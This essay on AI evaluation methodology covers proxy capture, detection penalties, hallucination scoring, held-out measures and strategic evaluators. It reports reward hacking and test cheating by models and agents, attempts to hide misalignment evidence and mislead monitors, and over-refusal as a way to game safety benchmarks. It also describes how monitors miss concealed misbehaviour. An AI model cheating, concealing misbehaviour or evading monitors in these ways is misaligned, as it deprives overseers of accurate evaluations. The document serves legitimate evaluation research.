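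Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. This is an extreme case of the clustering problem, and it explains why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. The 11.3-hour estimate, which looks the most solid, treats every task on which the model cheated as one it could not do. It also depends on METR detecting the cheating, because any missed cheat would count as a success. METR adds that the wording of the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

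METR therefore relied on other evidence, namely benchmark results that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. This was a sensible fallback, but METR's own tasks contributed little to the conclusion. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

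METR also found the cheating partly reassuring. The model misbehaved fairly openly, and OpenAI detected and reported this, which suggests that OpenAI would notice something worse. If a later model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, METR might become more concerned, because the model could have learned to evade detection. A fall in the number of captured passes is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator knows how well the monitor works.

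### How large a penalty has to be

If something learns from the score, a penalty can make capture a losing strategy. Suppose a capture earns 1 point when the monitor misses it and −p when the monitor catches it, which happens with probability d. An honest attempt earns q on average. On a pass-or-fail task, q is the chance of solving it honestly. The average return on capture is

(1 − d) − dp,

which is less than q when

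p > (1 − d − q) / d.

On a hard task with q = 0.2, a monitor that catches 60% of captures needs a penalty above 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. If it catches only 30%, the penalty must exceed 0.5/0.3 = 1.67.

The most common rule counts captures as failures, which sets p to zero. This is enough only if d is at least 1 − q. The monitor has to catch at least one capture in ten on a task that the model solves 90% of the time, but eight in ten on a task that it solves 20% of the time. The rule is therefore weakest on hard tasks, where cheating can raise a model's score the most.

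False alarms raise the necessary penalty. If the monitor also flags a share f of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns (1 − f)q − fp, and capture stops paying when

p > ((1 − d) − (1 − f)q) / (d − f).

| Captures caught (d) | Honest attempts flagged (f) | Penalty needed when q = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0% | 0.33 |
| 60% | 5% | 0.38 |
| 30% | 0% | 1.67 |
| 30% | 5% | 2.04 |

With the penalty in the last row (p = 2.04), false alarms reduce what an honest attempt earns on average from 0.20 to 0.09. This assumes that the monitor reads failed attempts too. If it reads only passes, the necessary penalty is about 1.76. The necessary penalty grows without limit as f approaches d, and no penalty can deter capture if the monitor flags honest work as often as captures.

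A penalty set exactly at the break-even point also estimates what the model would have scored by attempting every task honestly. In the example with 100 tasks, a monitor with 60% recall catches 12 of the 20 captures. Counting those 12 as failures gives a score of 58% instead of 50%, because the eight missed captures still pass. Deducting a third of a point for each of the 12 gives 50 + 8 − 4 = 54%, the same score the model would have earned if it had attempted all 20 tasks honestly and solved one in five. The estimate depends on how accurate q is, and an evaluator would have to take q from uncaptured tasks of similar difficulty.

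Evaluators can also give more credit for honesty. Suppose an agent gets half a point for reporting that a task is impossible. With d = 0.6, capture earns 0.4 even without a penalty, which is less than the half point for reporting. But if every such report earned the credit, the agent would score best by giving up on any task it had less than an even chance of solving. Evaluators can avoid this by giving the credit only when a reviewer confirms that the task was impossible.

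### When rejecting a cheat does not stop it

A penalised score changes behaviour only if someone uses it to train a model, optimise a prompt or pick the best-scoring model. In training, the penalty may also teach the model to hide the exploit, which lowers d. A finished model with fixed weights doesn't learn from its score, but it might still change its behaviour if it reads about the penalty in its instructions or in a record of other agents' work.

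Sumer Vaid tested the effect of such records in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (November 2026). Each agent had an impossible programming task, with one faulty test and a rule against cheating. It could also open a file that showed its teammates' code and whether the system had accepted or rejected it, but its weights never changed. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time, but 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated.

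Rejecting a cheat only partly deterred later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved one of 172 cheats. The next agent then saw the cheat, almost always with the label "rejected", and 59 of the 172 agents (34%) still cheated. In another experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat and penalised the teammate.

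Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an accepted cheat as permission, and they often cited the acceptance in their reasoning. The cheat also shows them code that passes the faulty test, which every correct solution fails. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission, but other agents can still see the code. If the second explanation is right, evaluators should remove rejected cheats from any record that other agents can read, but Vaid did not test this.

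Warnings worked better, but only when they came early. When the record had no labels and an honest agent sent a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20% of agents cheated. When the same warning came after the system had accepted the cheat, 82% did. Vaid therefore recommends labeling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests.

These results come from programming problems with one faulty test, and most of the agents ran on a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments show that marking a captured output as a failure does not stop it from influencing other agents. This doesn't contradict the penalty formula, which describes what a learner would learn to do if optimised for the score.

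### Guessing

Guessing is a simple way to raise an accuracy score. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 multiple-choice questions and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it admits that it doesn't know the other 40, but if it guesses, it averages a score of 70 and 30 wrong answers. When the score is meant to measure honesty about uncertainty, the ten lucky guesses are captured passes.

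Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive is one reason why models keep stating falsehoods with confidence. They checked ten popular evaluations and found that nine used right-or-wrong grading with no credit for "I don't know". They propose that a correct answer earn 1 point, an admission of ignorance 0, and a wrong answer −t/(1 − t). A model that is right with probability c then earns on average

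c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if c is greater than t. This is the deterrence formula again. A guess is a capture that the grader catches with probability 1 − c, and the honest alternative earns nothing.

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. (The paper prints 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) In the example, a penalty of 1 would give the guessing model 60 + 10 − 30 = 40 points, compared with 60 if it abstained instead of guessing.

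Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in the question. If they don't, a cautious model will do better under some penalties and a bold one under others, so the evaluation partly measures how well each model's caution happens to match the hidden penalty. They also want the penalty added to established benchmarks, since a few new hallucination tests would do little while most popular benchmarks still reward guessing. The effective threshold also depends on the grader's accuracy. If a judge model marks one in ten wrong answers as correct, a penalty of 3 makes answering worthwhile above about 72% confidence instead of 75%.

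Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, use a fixed penalty of 1. Their benchmark asks factual questions without tools and tells the model that it is better to abstain than to be wrong, but gives no numerical threshold. The net score is

100 × (correct − incorrect) / (all questions).

The penalty changed the ranking at launch. Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the highest accuracy, at 39%, but Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, with an accuracy of 36%. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of 36, because only three models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues therefore also report accuracy and the *hallucination rate*, which is the share of wrong answers among all wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions.

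Models now do much better, though on a revised set of 3,000 questions. Claude Fable 5.2 currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 imply that it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. Its hallucination rate, the share of the questions it doesn't answer correctly to which it gives a wrong answer, is therefore about 12/21, or 57%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rate, 4%, at some settings. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 108 = −29, lower than a model that never answers.

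Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes another approach. The company's overall index gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the non-hallucination rate (one minus the hallucination rate) a weight of 5%. This discourages guessing, but it can also lower a model's score when the model learns more. Suppose Claude Fable 5.2 learned the answers to another 1% of the questions, where it had previously abstained. Its higher accuracy would add 0.10 points to the index. But its wrong answers, still 12% of all questions, would be divided by the 20% it didn't answer correctly instead of 21%. Its hallucination rate would therefore rise from 57% to 60%, which would subtract 0.14 points and leave the index slightly lower. An evaluator who uses a ratio as a penalty should check for such cases before anyone optimises against it.

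### Combining several results

Most evaluations combine several results into one score, and the way they combine them determines whether high scores on some measures can make up for a severe failure on another. For example, a model that scores 0.9 for accuracy, 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for honesty has the same average as a model that scores 0.6 on all three.

| Method | Results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 | Results of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6 |
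|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 0 | 0.6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.6 |

The arithmetic mean can't distinguish the two models. If a developer optimised for it, the model could lose all of its honesty as long as its other results rose enough. The geometric mean and the minimum prevent this.

They also limit how much a captured component can add. Suppose the second model learns to exploit the helpfulness scorer and raises its helpfulness score from 0.6 to 0.9 without becoming more helpful. The arithmetic mean rises to 0.70 and the geometric mean to 0.69, while the minimum stays at 0.6. But the minimum gives no protection if the captured component is the lowest one.

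Strict rules are more sensitive to scoring mistakes. If a false alarm sets one component to zero, the geometric mean and the minimum are both zero. Ordinary noise also lowers the minimum. If all three true values are 0.6 and each measurement has an independent standard error of 0.05, the lowest measurement will average about 0.56.

Several current benchmarks use a gate, which sets the score to zero after a serious violation. In AutomationBench-AA, agents complete office tasks in simulated business software. An agent that breaks a guardrail, for example by changing a record it must leave alone, scores 0 for the task. Otherwise, its score is the percentage of objectives it completed. An agent that does nothing also scores 0, so the benchmark doesn't reward inaction, as some safety tests do. But the gate treats minor and serious violations alike, and once an agent has broken one guardrail, breaking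 another doesn't lower its score further.

FrontierCode 2.0, a test of changes to real open-source software, applies a gate to cheating by scoring an attempt 0 if a scanner flags it for looking up the solution. By the deterrence formula, this discourages lookups on hard tasks only if the scanner catches most of them. AutomationBench-AA is better placed to detect violations because ordinary code checks every listed guardrail.

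Another strict method requires every criterion to pass. GDP.pdf, which tests how well models answer questions about long professional documents, has about 13 criteria per task. A model that met each criterion 95% of the time, independently of the others, would get full marks on only about half of the tasks. Artificial Analysis publishes both the share of tasks with full marks and the average share of criteria passed, which helps readers distinguish a model that narrowly misses many tasks from one that fails them badly.

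### Rubric items that take points away

A rubric with only positive items never penalises a model for adding text. For a question about an idiom's meaning, an answer that lists ten possible meanings will probably include the right one and earn the points. Negative items counter this strategy by deducting points for specific faults.

Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluency*, used negative items to test four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture. Native speakers first wrote positive criteria from the correct answer, before they saw any model's output. They then read each response and added a penalty for every error that it introduced, such as an invented origin for a phrase. The score for a response is

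100 × (points earned − penalties) / (points available).

A score can be negative because Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues regard an answer that compounds a mistake with fabrications as misleading, and therefore worse than an unhelpful one. Every model had at least one negative score, and GPT-5.6 had the lowest, at −44.8. Setting that score to zero would raise GPT-5.6's average by 1.4 points. Its average was 52.6 and the leader's was 53.1, so allowing negative scores could affect the order, although the leader also had two negative scores.

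The weakness of this method is that the penalties differ between models. Reviewers who read one model's answers more closely will find more to penalise. Fixing the negative items in advance would make the comparison fairer but would miss any exploit nobody had foreseen. An evaluator can get most of both benefits by combining the faults found in all the models' outputs into one list and rescoring every output with it.

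A useful negative item for the honesty judge would deduct points for hedging a claim when the model is not uncertain about it. The evaluator could test for uncertainty by asking the same question several times and checking whether the answer changes.

### Correcting for length

When a judge favours long answers, evaluators can correct for this by estimating how much scores rise with length and comparing models as if their answers were equally long. For example, Artificial Analysis lists its results on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, as length-adjusted.

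Suppose model A averages 7.4 points with 400-word answers, and model B averages 7.0 with 250-word answers. Within each model's answers, each extra 100 words is associated with 0.4 more points. After adjusting both models to 300 words, A scores 7.4 − 0.4 = 7.0 and B scores 7.0 + 0.2 = 7.2, so B ranks higher.

But longer answers may score better because they contain more. The padding edits used to test judges can separate length from content. Suppose 100 words of padding add only 0.1 points. The other 0.3 points then presumably reflect content, and removing them would penalize model A for being informative. With the smaller correction, A scores 7.3 and B 7.05, so A stays ahead. The padding test gives the more relevant number because it measures how much length alone could raise a score.

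A length correction has to match the judge. Lukassen and colleagues found that judge models from 2026 penalise padding, so a correction designed for an older judge could make the error worse. The correction also applies only to answers similar in length to those used to estimate it. If optimisation produces answers three times as long, the evaluator has to estimate the effect of length again. A model that can no longer raise its score through length may also raise it through headings or tone instead.

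### What to report

Evaluators who adjust a score for capture should publish the raw score, the penalised score, the detection rate and the rule. In the example with 100 tasks, the raw score is 70%, and it falls to 50% when captures count as failures. The difference shows how much the score depends on the rule, and readers can ignore the choice of rule if the difference is smaller than the statistical uncertainty. When the difference is as large as it was for GPT-5.6 Sol, no single figure is adequate, and METR was right to publish all three.

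Readers need the detection rate to account for captures that the monitor missed. If reviewers have confirmed 20 of the 70 passes as captured, a detection rate of 80% implies about 45 legitimate passes, while a rate of 50% implies only about 30. Evaluators should measure the detection rate separately for each model they compare, because a model whose exploits are harder to spot will otherwise look more honest than it is. They should also report the false-alarm rate.

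The description of the rule should include what counted as capture, who confirmed the cases, the size of any penalty and whether the model knew about it. Evaluators should choose the rule before they see the results, so they can't pick the one that favours the model they prefer. If they change it later, they can give the score under both rules.

CAISI also recommends sharing transcripts, or at least those for a representative subset of tasks when the rest must stay private. Evaluators who can't share any can still publish their test settings and how they reviewed the transcripts. The SWE-bench repository hosts logs of leaderboard submissions. When people discovered that agents could find fixes in the code's history, outsiders used those logs to work out how much the loophole had affected the published scores.

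## Keeping some measures out of training

Evaluators can penalise only the captures they notice, so a developer who keeps optimising a score needs a way to notice new ones. Developers usually do this with a *held-out measure*, a second measure of the same property that they don't train on or use to choose between models. It can be a set of expert verdicts or a benchmark that the people running the training have never seen.

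### The divergence test

The developer records both the optimised score and the held-out measure at regular points during optimisation. If both rise, the gain is probably real, but if only the score rises, the developer should suspect proxy capture.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the developer of the honesty judge saves five versions of the model during tuning, and experts read 200 answers from each. (As before, the judge never fails an honest answer.)

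| Version | Judge passes | Experts confirm | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| 1 | 60% | 54% | 6% |
| 2 | 70% | 58% | 12% |
| 3 | 80% | 57% | 23% |
| 4 | 88% | 52% | 36% |

Up to version 2, about two thirds of the gain is real. After that, the judge's figure rises another 18 points while the experts' figure falls 6. With samples this size, a 6-point fall could easily be chance. But the share of false passes triples, and that change is nearly six times its standard error. The developer can therefore detect the divergence and go back to version 2 well before anyone can show that honesty has declined.

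Even without proxy capture, a held-out measure can stay flat while the training score rises. It may have reached its ceiling, be too noisy to show the gain, or cover a part of the property that the training didn't affect. A rise in both measures can also mislead if they share a flaw, as the user ratings and A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o did.

Using the held-out measure to choose between versions also biases its score for the chosen version. A developer who picks version 2 because the experts liked it best needs a third measure for an unbiased final figure.

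### Training against several benchmarks at once

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) combined heavy optimisation with several layers of held-out measures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who tested judges on scientific claims.) AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train ten faults out of small open models (2 to 7 billion parameters). The faults included deception, sycophancy, power seeking, concealing uncertainty and obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes (*prompt injection*).

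Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature and the other agents' results, proposed a training method, and described it in writing before seeing any score. A monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied a stronger model's answers. If the monitor approved the method, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result.

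| Measure | Role |
|---|---|
| Three to five safety benchmarks | The agents optimised these. They knew the names and starting scores but never saw the test items. |
| One hidden benchmark | The agents never saw it. The researchers used it to choose among the leading methods for the later tests. |
| Three capability benchmarks | A method failed if the model became clearly worse at general knowledge, arithmetic or following instructions. |
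| Petri audits | Nobody selected on these in the main experiments, so they were the final test. |

For deception, for example, the agents optimised three parts of the MASK honesty benchmark, and the hidden benchmark was DeceptionBench. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − starting score) / (1 − starting score).

A model that went from 0.60 to 0.70 would get 0.25. The geometric mean combined these shares, so a method that failed to improve one benchmark scored zero overall.

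For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods chosen for further testing kept their gains on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. In the Petri audits, an auditor model invents a scenario and talks to the target for one, three or five turns, and a judge rates the worst behaviour from 1 to 10. The trained models did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison in these audits. The agents' best methods beat the proposals of 28 safety researchers on all seven faults the researchers worked on, although the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

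The winning scores on the optimised benchmarks are less reliable, because each is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. If 150 methods each had a true pass rate of 50% on a 200-question test, with independent errors, the highest score would average about 59%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this bias. The bias doesn't affect the top-ranked method's result on the hidden benchmark, because the ranking didn't use that result.

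Noise also limits what we can learn from the study about why the agents succeeded. On sycophancy, agents that could read one another's results achieved 23.3% of the possible improvement, compared with 17.1% for agents that couldn't. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same set-up differed by more than this 6.2-point gap.

### When the agents optimised only one benchmark

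Chen and colleagues repeated the prompt-injection experiment with a single benchmark as the target. The best method achieved 70.9% of the possible improvement on that benchmark, but −11.9% and 2.0% on the two benchmarks that the agents had optimised in the main experiment. The divergence test clearly detected a gain in the benchmark score that did not reflect an improvement in the property.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave the same result. Three teams, each with eight agents, optimised different benchmarks, and every team raised its own score. On the benchmarks a team hadn't seen, its best method changed the average score by no more than 0.03. Refusing more requests was an easy way to score well. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests achieved 80.1% of the possible improvement, while the accepted methods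 achieved 28.6%.

Using several benchmarks helped, but the divergence test gives some reason for concern about this approach too. For two faults, the researchers ran Petri audits, in which lower ratings are safer, on methods from different places in the ranking, including some they didn't plan to use.

| Method's place in the ranking | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
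| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the improvement in the audits came from reaching the middle of the ranking. Moving from the middle to the top raised the optimised score but improved the audit result only slightly. The models may have already learned all they could from the benchmarks, or models this small may not be able to get much safer in 30 minutes of training. The gains may also have continued too slowly for the audits to detect. Four methods for each of two faults are too few to tell these explanations apart.

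The capability check was weak because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Chance is unlikely to explain a drop in all ten, although several of the runs shared a target model. The check rules out a collapse in the three abilities it covers, but it does not measure any others.

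In two further runs, the agents trained much larger models on ten safety measures at once, with the Petri score as the target. The smaller model's highest-scoring version reached 48.02 but refused too many harmless requests. Its best version that passed every check scored 21.61. Without the check on refusals, the agents would have delivered a less helpful model with more than twice the score. Since the agents optimised the Petri score in these runs, it could no longer serve as a held-out measure. The same caveat applies to a run in which Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65% on a Petri-based score, close to the released model's 72%.

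A monitor also read the records of all 1,601 proposed methods, and the researchers excluded 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the monitor that approved proposals (some cases involved more than one kind of cheating). Only the resubmissions worked. One of them reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported method. The 2.4% includes only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

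The study is good evidence that optimising several different proxies can improve a well-understood property beyond those proxies, but much weaker evidence about alignment in general. The hidden benchmarks were designed to test the same mechanism as the optimised ones, and for power seeking and privacy they were other parts of the benchmark used for optimisation. Nobody has tested whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and agents can't optimise against a fault that has no benchmark yet.

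### Which measures to train on

Researchers disagree about which proxies a developer should train on and which to keep out of training. Training on a proxy can produce the wanted behaviour or behaviour that merely scores well on it, and the proxy is then a poor way to tell which one the developer has got.

MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues for keeping some tests of misalignment out of training and using them only to check trained models. Suppose 10% of a developer's training ideas produce an aligned model. 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones pass a test, but a small change to the weights would make any failing model pass. If the developer trains on the test, MacDermott expects the model to pass but still have only a 10% chance of being aligned. If the developer trains without the test and discards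 every model that fails it, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of 100 will pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is an intuition about how training works, as MacDermott admits. The second strategy also takes five or six complete training runs on average to get one pass. It does little if aligned models are rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely as the others to pass, a model that passes has just a 2% chance of being aligned. Discarding models also won't help if alignment is so hard that none of the developer's ideas work.

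One commenter on the post objects that training on a test can also change how many models are aligned. In MacDermott's example, if training raised the aligned share from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off than with the 50% it gets by discarding models that fail, even if every misaligned model now passed. The arithmetic is right, but the developer could not tell whether the share was 60% or still 10% unless some other measure had stayed out of training.

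*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay from 2026, makes the case for training on some proxies. All alignment training already uses them, since human raters and judge models are proxies, and the essay considers today's models fairly well aligned as a result. It names several conditions:

- The proxies should be accurate, and different enough that one catches what another misses.
- The developer should keep some proxies for evaluation, and their failures should have little correlation with those of the proxies in training.
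- When a proxy detects misbehaviour, the developer should prefer a targeted response, such as training on the principle the model violated, to a simple penalty.
- The developer should test the safety of each particular training set-up instead of relying on results from another.

An experiment by the research group FAR.AI, cited in the essay, supports the condition on accuracy. When the lie detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied more than 85% of the time. The rate of lying fell below 25% when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, or when training strongly penalized moving away from an honest starting model.

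The other side's main worry also has experimental support. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports that penalising what a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal misbehaviour instead of avoiding it. Bronson Schoen, whom the essay quotes, therefore wants developers to have a held-out detector that they are confident training hasn't compromised. Schoen also expects companies to use any helpful technique until someone proves that it causes concealment, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. John Wentworth goes further and objects to optimising even against measures of a model's outputs, because this rewards bad behaviour that looks good.

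Neel Nanda, who researches the internals of models, thinks it is too early to rule out training on internal measures. If a developer trains against a fixed probe, a new probe may still work afterwards. Nanda is more worried about retraining the probe every few steps, because the model may develop internal states that no probe can easily read.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since most of them want to keep at least one measure out of training. The essay, however, suggests that a developer might safely train on every available detector if the detectors are varied enough. This seems to be its weakest claim, because the developer would have nothing left to check whether the training had worked. A developer could test how varied the detectors are by training a small model against one of them and measuring how much worse the others become at catching the remaining misbehaviour.

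A measure reserved for evaluation can also enter training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed Claude models' written reasoning to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time and affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, among others. An evaluator should therefore check the training records, not just the plan, before treating a measure as held out.

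METR would also worry if later models misbehaved less visibly than GPT-5.6 Sol did, because they might be concealing it. This is a realistic possibility, since the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence of misalignment. METR gave OpenAI credit for avoiding training against the model's written reasoning. It also thinks an ordinary pre-release test can't settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

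### Repairing the scorer again and again

When the divergence test reveals an exploit, the natural response is to repair the scorer and continue. Closing the loophole is safer than penalizing detected uses of it. Once stock phrases no longer raise the honesty judge's score, even undetected ones go unrewarded, so the model gains nothing by disguising them.

But each repair makes the next check less informative. Suppose the judge has ten flaws that each cause the same number of false passes, and the experts' usual check can detect eight of them, so it initially catches four false passes in five. After the developer repairs those eight flaws and tunes the model again, the tuning can exploit only the other two, and every remaining false pass comes from them. The check then finds nothing, just as it would if the judge were sound. A clean result after eight repairs is therefore much weaker evidence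 of a sound judge than a clean result on the first attempt.

A developer can reduce this problem by rescoring old outputs and repeating every earlier edit test after a repair, since a new rule can reopen an old flaw. The next round of training should start from a version that predates the exploit, because a model that has already learned one exploit may need only a small change to find the next. The developer should then look for new exploits with a measure that was not used to find the old ones, and report how many repairs it took to get a clean result.

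### Evaluating a strategic developer

The discussion so far has assumed that the developer wants to know the truth about its own model, but an outside evaluator may face a developer that mainly wants a high score. Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in *Strategic Evaluation*. The evaluator cares about performance on all tasks, weighted by their importance to society, but knows only some of them. The developer may know others, for example from its private benchmarks. The evaluator announces how it will score models, and the developer then builds the model it expects to score best.

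If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else. Truong and colleagues prove that for any such list there are possible worlds in which the developer's best choice is bad for society, because an important task is missing from the list. Suppose the evaluator instead keeps its tasks private and scores the model on one chosen at random. The developer's best choice is then to do well on average across everything it thinks might come up, and society's loss is at most

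4B × V(μ, π).

Here B is the most that two models can differ on one task, μ is the true importance of the tasks, π is the developer's belief about what the evaluator will test, and V is the total variation distance between μ and π. The loss can never exceed B, so the bound is informative only if V is below a quarter.

Random selection works by making the developer prepare for tasks that the evaluator may not have. If the developer knows about a kind of deception that the evaluator has never heard of, and thinks it might be on the test, the developer has a reason to fix it. But if neither of them knows about a fault, random selection doesn't help.

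The advantage also fades as the developer learns what the evaluator really tests. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round and there are |F| tasks in all, the bound on the loss after t rounds becomes

4B × kt / (kt + |F|).

(This requires the developer's initial belief to carry as much weight as |F| observations. The prior printed in the paper carries the weight of only one, which would make the leak much faster.) A small k slows the leak but makes the score noisier, since its variance is about σ²/k, where σ² is the variance between tasks.

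### How a pool of items runs out

The same trade-off applies to individual test items. Suppose an evaluator has a private pool of 400 honesty questions, and a model answers half of them honestly. In each round, the evaluator draws k questions at random and then returns them to the pool. The developer records every question and trains the model to pass the ones it has seen, without making it more honest on the rest. After t rounds, the developer has seen this share of the pool, on average:

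1 − (1 − k/400)ᵗ.

The expected score in the next round is 50% plus half of that share.

| Rounds so far | Pool seen, k = 25 | Next score, k = 25 | Pool seen, k = 100 | Next score, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 6% | 53% | 25% | 63% |
| 4 | 23% | 61% | 68% | 84% |
| 12 | 54% | 77% | 97% | 98% |

With 25 questions, the standard error of the first score is about 10 points, so the evaluator won't notice the 3 points of inflation after one round. Using 100 questions reduces the standard error to about 4 points but leaves the pool nearly useless after a dozen rounds. Four rounds of 25 reveal about as much of the pool as one round of 100, and their average is about as precise, but the evaluator can decide after each round whether to use more questions.

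If the evaluator retires each question after use, the expected score stays at 50%. The pool lasts 16 rounds of 25 questions or four rounds of 100. After that, the evaluator must write k new questions for every round.

If the evaluator only adds new questions of the same kind, the developer can't train on the exact items, but it can still learn which topics and formats the evaluator favours and neglect everything else. Truong and colleagues conclude that the evaluator must also fill the gaps in its coverage, and needs outside feedback to find them. This feedback can include users' reports of failures that the tests didn't predict, audits of which languages and skills the tests cover, and comparisons of how models rank on different subsets of the tasks.

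They also derive a rule for the number of tasks to reveal. If the evaluator corrects a fraction ρ of its task distribution in each round, the best number is

k* = σρ|F| / (√(ρ|F|) − σ).

Under the rule, an evaluator who corrects gaps faster can reveal more. It isn't an exact recommendation, because it adds the variance of the score to a limit on misalignment as if one unit of each mattered equally. With 400 pass-or-fail tasks, σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.1, the evaluator would reveal three or four tasks, which gives a standard error of more than 25 points, and few evaluators would accept an error that large.

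Truong and colleagues tested the theory in a simulation built from 48 models' results on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. The simulated evaluator knew about only four of the eight underlying skills. Misalignment grew steadily without correction, and faster when the evaluator revealed more. With correction, it rose at first and then fell. The simulation involved no real developers, and the theory depends on beliefs that are hard to measure. Correction may also be slow in practice. HELM, a well-known public benchmark collection, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

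Secrecy also has drawbacks, since outsiders can't check the test, and a company that both writes it and sells services to developers may favour its clients. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) recommends keeping the questions, answers and pass marks private while publishing what the test measures and the evidence for that. The SAT, an American college entrance exam, works roughly this way. NIST keeps the data for its face-recognition tests secret, often even after a test is over, but publishes detailed results.

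AI tests leak more easily than exams for people. When an evaluator tests a model through its developer's servers, the developer receives every question and may log it. Evaluators who can't control the logging can be sure a question is private only until they first use it, so they should plan their question pools as if they had to retire each question after one use.

### Should auditing chase a number?

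Whole research fields can also optimise a proxy. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposes a proxy for alignment auditing, the search for hidden faults in a model. Researchers would plant known faults in test models, let AI agents look for them, and measure how much each new tool raises the agents' success rate. Marks argues that without such a number, researchers can't easily tell which approaches are working, newcomers don't know what to work on, and the field defers to a few prominent people.

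Richard Ngo disagrees strongly in the comments. Ngo argues that great science develops new concepts that old metrics can't score, and that if physics had settled on a metric after Galileo, it would have missed most of its later progress. Ngo also considers bad metrics worse than none because they mislead people, and wants junior researchers to understand misalignment better than anyone else does rather than optimise proxies that other people designed.

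Marks replies that solving a problem nobody else can is a good way to show that an insight is real, as the physicists who built the atomic bomb did. Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none, but is defending one particular metric and wants to hear objections to it.

Among the other commenters, Ryan Greenblatt worries that the planted faults will differ from the kinds of misalignment that matter most, partly because current models are bad at keeping secrets. Fabien Roger expects most tools to find a given fault either almost always or almost never, so he thinks building good test models is harder and more valuable than measuring small gains. Marks estimates that the best existing test model took 8 to 12 months of one person's work, though a similar one might now take 1.5 to 3 months.

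Marks's caveats partly address Ngo's objection. When Marks wrote, the field had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, and Marks's team had used it both to develop and to evaluate their agents. Marks also fears that researchers will develop tools that work only on planted faults, and suggests testing on faults that arose naturally, such as the sycophancy of the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Those cases could serve as the field's held-out measure. If success on planted faults kept rising while success on natural ones stayed flat, researchers would have reason to stop trusting the planted-fault results. But the natural faults would all be ones that somebody had already found, so Ngo's objection would still apply to kinds of misalignment that nobody has thought of yet.
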